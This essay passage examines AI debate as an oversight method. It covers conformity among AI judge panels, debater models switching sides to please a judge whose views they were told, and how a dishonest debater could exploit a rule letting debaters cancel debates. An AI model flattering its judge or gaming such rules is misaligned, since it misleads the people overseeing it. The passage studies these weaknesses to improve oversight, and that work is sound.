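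Yang and colleagues found that juries mixing models from different companies still did worse than independent jurors would have. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge, at 89.55 percent.

AI judges that talk to each other also conform. In one test, Carro and colleagues gave two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 one belief and a third copy the opposite belief, then had the three discuss a debate. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

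When agreement was optional, minority judges gave way to the majority more often when they were right (26 percent of the time) than when they were wrong (18 percent). Carro and colleagues say this could challenge the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute, although the difference was not always statistically reliable.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels of seven Claude copies. In the mixed panels, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and a wrong one 28 percent of the time. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven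 did not reliably change its accuracy.

A developer should therefore be wary of unanimous verdicts from similar judges. Dewan reaches a related conclusion in *When Consensus Acquits* about courts that a powerful outsider has captured. If the outsider can force the judges to agree, unanimity becomes a sign of capture, and the best rule is not to convict on it. Copies of one model can agree without any outside pressure.

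### Debaters who tell the judge what he wants to hear

Better judges may not be enough if the debaters adapt to them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models would adapt to a judge when free to choose a side. They first asked four models several times for their own views on 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it. For instance, one model put duty ahead of retribution, so they told it that its judge was a vindictive person who sympathised with vigilantes.

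All four models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but they seldom switched when they knew nothing about the judge. Switching also seems to have made them less persuasive, because they were more persuasive when they argued for their original view. But the actual judge was an AI model instructed to stay objective, so it did not hold the opinions that the debaters were trying to appeal to. The experiment can't show whether flattery would have worked on a judge who did.

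In the original debate proposal, the debaters choose their own answers. If they know that a judge supports gun control, both may decide to defend the 40 percent figure, and then the judge never hears the case against it. Telling the debaters about the judge did no harm in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers had assigned one debater to each side.

The easiest precaution is to tell debaters nothing about the judge and to assign them opposite answers. But assigning answers trains one debater to argue for something false, and a debater that reads the judge's questions may soon guess the judge's views anyway.

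### Choosing and training the judges

Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone with no prior leaning who doesn't know which answer the AI favours. A developer could hide the AI's answer fairly easily. Finding people without a leaning is harder on subjects tied to group identity, because people with no opinion about guns, for example, may also know very little about them.

Judges who start out uncertain may do better, but the evidence is modest. In the COVID-19 debates, judges whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100 finished with 76.7 percent of their answers right, compared with 70.7 percent for those who began at 70 or more. Those in between did worst, at 66.7 percent, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as confidence rose. In the technology debates, judges with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

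Selecting uncertain people as judges is also hard to combine with weighted voting, which gives more power to confident ones. The two are compatible only if a judge's confidence after the debate reflects the arguments and not the loyalty the judge started with. A developer could check this by comparing each judge's confidence before and after the debate.

Irving and Askell hoped to train good judges as well as find them. One experiment with AI judges suggests that training can work but may make debate less necessary. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits the 2018 experiment in which a judge saw only a few pixels of an image. With an untrained judge, a single AI adviser misled the judge more often as the adviser became more capable, while debate remained as effective as before. When the judge kept training against the AI systems it faced, debate was only about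 as effective as a single adviser, probably because a judge who gets regular feedback learns to detect the adviser's tricks without an opponent's help. Human judges of political questions seldom get such feedback, so debate may still be useful to them.

### Letting debaters block a question

Another approach is to keep questions away from judges who are likely to get them wrong. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could block questions they think people are likely to be biased about. A safety case gives a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an imagined AI that does research inside an AI company.

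They expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over the course of training, so they worry about systematic ones. They would test judges on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, but admit that success there may not carry over to other subjects. No one yet knows how small the systematic error would need to be. They also restrict the AI to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and leave out value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased on the questions that remain. Under this restriction, the judges would never see a question about gun statistics.

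Buhl and colleagues mention blocking only briefly, as something for future research, and the details will be difficult. Suppose either debater can cancel a debate. A debater gains 1 point for a win, loses 1 point for a loss, and gets 0 points if the debate is cancelled. When gun-control supporters judge the 40 percent figure, the honest debater wins 35 percent of the time and loses 0.3 points on average, so cancelling is the better choice. The AI then gives no answer instead of a false one, as intended.

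When gun-rights supporters judge, however, the dishonest debater wins only 25 percent of the time and loses 0.5 points on average, so it cancels the debate too. Whichever side expects to lose will cancel, so only evenly matched debates will remain.

Deducting points for a block can make this worse. When a block loses a debater 0.4 points, the honest debater no longer gains by blocking the biased judges, but the dishonest debater still blocks the good ones. The rule fails because the decision to block depends on a debater's chance of losing, which can be high either because the judges are biased or because the debater is wrong. Someone other than the judges would have to check the claim of bias, since the judges would otherwise be ruling on their own fairness.

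### Who decides which questions people are too biased to judge

A developer could look for bias by comparing how different groups judge the same debate. If 75 of 100 gun-rights supporters side with one debater, but only 35 of 100 gun-control supporters do, the gap is 40 percentage points, give or take about 13. At least one group is probably letting its loyalties or prior beliefs affect its verdict. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, which makes it especially useful for the questions that debate is meant for. The developer could then leave the question out of training until better evidence turned up.

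The test would miss any bias that both groups share. It would also flag questions that one group knows more about, as gun owners might about how people buy guns. Someone must also choose which groups to compare, and a developer who checked for differences between political parties might never notice differences between religions.

Blocking answers whenever groups disagree also makes an AI least useful on the subjects where people most need an impartial answer. Any organised group could stop the AI from answering a question by having its members vote together.

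To remove the biased judges, a developer would have to know which side is wrong before choosing the panel, and a developer who knew that would not need a debate. If gun-control supporters do badly on the 40 percent figure, a panel without them will do better. But on a false claim that gun-rights supporters like, the developer would have to remove those supporters instead. Excluding one group from every question about guns would leave no one inclined to challenge the false claims that the other group likes.

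Removing individuals who do badly on test questions is easier to defend. A group that is right 35 percent of the time on average may include people who are right 80 percent of the time, and those people would be especially valuable because their own side might listen to them. However, the test questions would have to involve the same loyalties as the claims being judged.

A balanced panel matters when people can't check the answer for themselves, because who the judges were is one of the few things they can go on. It isn't needed for facts that outsiders can check, such as the boiling point of water. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party changed their minds 23 percent less. If a developer had excluded every gun-control supporter from the panel, critics could truthfully accuse it of favouring the other side, and the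 people most in need of the correction would have a good reason to doubt it.

Whoever chooses the judges can also use that choice to control the verdicts. Dewan distinguishes forcing a court to agree from packing it, which leaves dissenters free to object but ensures that they lose. With the invented numbers above, replacing one gun-rights supporter with a gun-control supporter on a panel of seven cuts the chance of a correct verdict from 68 to 55 percent, and few people outside the company would notice the change. If developers published how each group of judges voted, outsiders could at least see which verdicts depended on the panel's make-up.
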